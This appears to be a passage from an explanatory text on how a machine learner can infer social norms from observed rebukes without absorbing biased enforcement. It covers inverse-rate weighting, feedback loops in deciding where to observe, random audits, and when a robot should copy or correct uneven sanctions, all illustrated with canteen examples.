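In the last experiment, people who had read the tweets whose outrage was overestimated also thought it more acceptable to post new outraged messages in that network. They had inferred a metanorm from anger that the tweets' writers said they had not felt. A learner trained on readers' labels of outrage could make the same mistake. Its designers could check the labels by asking some of the writers how angry they had been.

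### Forty rebukes and ten

Suppose students and professors each leave 100 trays in the canteen, in the same places and at the same times of day. The staff rebuke students 40 times and professors 10 times. A learner that counts rebukes will infer a stricter rule for students. Dividing the rebukes by the number of trays, which helped to compare canteens earlier, makes no difference because both groups left the same number.

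Statisticians who work with uneven samples often use inverse-rate weighting. If the learner knows that the staff scold students for 40% of the acts they disapprove of, each rebuke of a student stands for 1/0.4, or 2.5, such acts. If they scold professors for only 10%, each rebuke of a professor stands for ten. In general:

estimated number of disapproved acts = sum over all rebukes of (1 ÷ enforcement rate for that kind of offender)

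That gives 40 × 2.5 = 100 for the students and 10 × 10 = 100 for the professors. The learner can now conclude that the staff disapprove of both groups' trays equally.

The learner must get the enforcement rates from a source other than these rebukes. If it calculated them by dividing 40 by 100 and 10 by 100, it would reach a total of 100 for any act that anyone had rebuked. For example, if 100 diners wore hats and one eccentric person scolded two of them, the enforcement rate would be 2%, each rebuke would count 50 times, and the learner would conclude that the staff disapproved of all 100 hats. This calculation assumes that people disapprove of every case, but whether they do is what the learner was trying to find out.

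With independent rates, the method can give different answers. If the staff had scolded professors only five times, the professors' total would be 50, and the learner would have some reason to think that the staff really mind professors' trays less. But it should not be too sure, because large weights magnify chance variation. With a true rate of 10%, the number of rebukes in 100 cases would typically vary by about three either way, which changes the professors' total by about 30, compared with about 12 for the students' total. A single rebuke that had nothing to do with trays would also add ten to the professors' total.

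Weighting the rebukes cannot correct for offences that people never punish. If the dean leaves 100 trays and nobody dares to object, there are no rebukes to weight, and the learner has the same data as it would if the dean were allowed to leave them.

### When suspicion decides where to look

A learner can also create bias by choosing where to observe. Suppose a robot can watch one of the canteen's two halls each lunchtime, and exactly one rebuke occurs in each hall every lunchtime. The robot begins with a record of four rebukes in the east hall and one in the west, perhaps because of where it happened to stand in its first week. If it chooses halls in proportion to this record, it will spend about 80 of the next 100 lunchtimes in the east hall. Its record will then be about 84 to 21, still four to one, so the new observations will appear to confirm its first impression. If it instead always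 goes to the hall with more recorded rebukes, the record will be 104 to 1.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled this kind of loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, police decide where to patrol by drawing a ball from an urn, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. They put the ball back and add another of the same colour if they discover a crime. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its colour eventually makes up almost all the balls, and the police rarely patrol the other neighbourhood. Also counting crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it.

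Their solution makes the system less likely to count a discovery in a place where it was more likely to send police. This works much like inverse-rate weighting, and the rates are easy to get because the system chose them. The robot watched the east hall with a probability of 0.8, so it can count each rebuke there as 1.25 and each one in the west hall as five. Both halls then come to about 100. But if it never watches the west hall, it again has no rebukes to multiply, so it has to go there sometimes even when it expects to learn little.

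This corrects only for where the robot looks. If the staff in both halls are harder on students, the robot will learn that bias even if it divides its time evenly. If the robot also starts to scold students, and counts its own scoldings or those of staff who copy it as evidence, it will create a second loop, as the agents in the berry game did.

### Checking the sanctions against something else

The robot's designers could try to find out what people disapprove of by auditing a random sample of acts. They would pick, say, 50 of the professors' abandoned trays at random, whether or not anybody had objected, and ask diners privately about each one. If diners disapproved of 45 and the staff had rebuked professors for five of those, the enforcement rate for professors would be about 11%. This is the independent figure the weighting requires, and the designers could then apply it to thousands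 of trays they had not audited. The audit would also cover the dean. The designers would need to sample acts rather than rebukes, because a random sample of rebukes would be as biased as the staff's enforcement.

An audit needs a list of acts to sample from and either footage or witnesses. An anonymous survey of what people approve of is often cheaper. It is also the best remedy for insincere enforcement, particularly if it asks respondents both whether they mind an act and whether they think others do. If few people mind but most think others do, the norm probably depends on pretence. However, a survey may overstate disapproval, as the one in Athens perhaps did, and like Pepper it can ask only about the acts on its list.

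A learner that cannot ask anyone can still model the sanctioner's motives, as Radkani and colleagues' model does. This approach needs no extra data, but its conclusions depend heavily on the learner's first impression of the sanctioner, and the model must include the right motives. If it includes spite and selfishness but not the wish to look sincere, it will wrongly conclude that the students at the wine tasting believed in the norm they enforced.

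A learner that compares sanctioners from opposed groups has to guess less about their motives. Suppose supporters of two rival football teams eat in the canteen and scold each other at every opportunity. If supporters of both teams also scold their own friends for leaving trays, a grudge is not a plausible explanation. But a learner that trusts only what rivals agree on will miss norms that belong to one group and reproduce any prejudice the rivals share. If both sets of supporters are ruder to the cleaners than to anybody else, their agreement does not show that stricter rules apply to cleaners.

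Where practical, a random audit seems the best way to handle uneven enforcement, because the other methods rely more on assumptions about people the learner does not yet understand.

### Copying the pattern or correcting it

Suppose the robot has learned that the staff are four times as likely to scold a student as a professor. It has good reasons to reproduce this pattern in some of its answers. If a student asks what will happen when she leaves her tray, an answer averaged over students and professors would mislead her. People who face harsher enforcement most need to know about it.

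The difference in enforcement may also be part of the norm. Canteen staff rarely scold someone on crutches for leaving a tray, and a learner that "corrected" this would invent a duty that nobody believes in. Inverse-rate weighting assumes that the two groups' acts are alike in every way that matters to those judging them. A designer who assumes this about a foreign culture, where age or rank may properly change what a person owes others, could easily replace that culture's norm with her own.

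The case for correcting the pattern is strongest when the learner will sanction people, decide whom to watch or announce the rule. If the robot copies the staff when it reminds diners about their trays, it will bother students four times as often for the same thing. It could do this at every meal without tiring, and students might find it harder to accuse a machine of favouritism. The staff may not want the robot to copy them, because people who enforce a rule unevenly often believe that the rule applies to everyone.

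One way to decide is to see how people respond when somebody points out the difference. Suppose a student says, "You never tell the professors." If the staff explain that professors have only ten minutes between lectures, and the other diners think that reasonable, the rule probably makes an exception for professors. If the staff look embarrassed, it probably doesn't. But people may defend a privilege because they are afraid of the people who have it, so it would be better to ask them anonymously and include the students.

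The robot can keep two separate estimates, one of whom the staff will scold and one of what people in the canteen disapprove of. It could then warn a student that she is more likely to be told off than her professor, and still remind them both equally often to return their trays.
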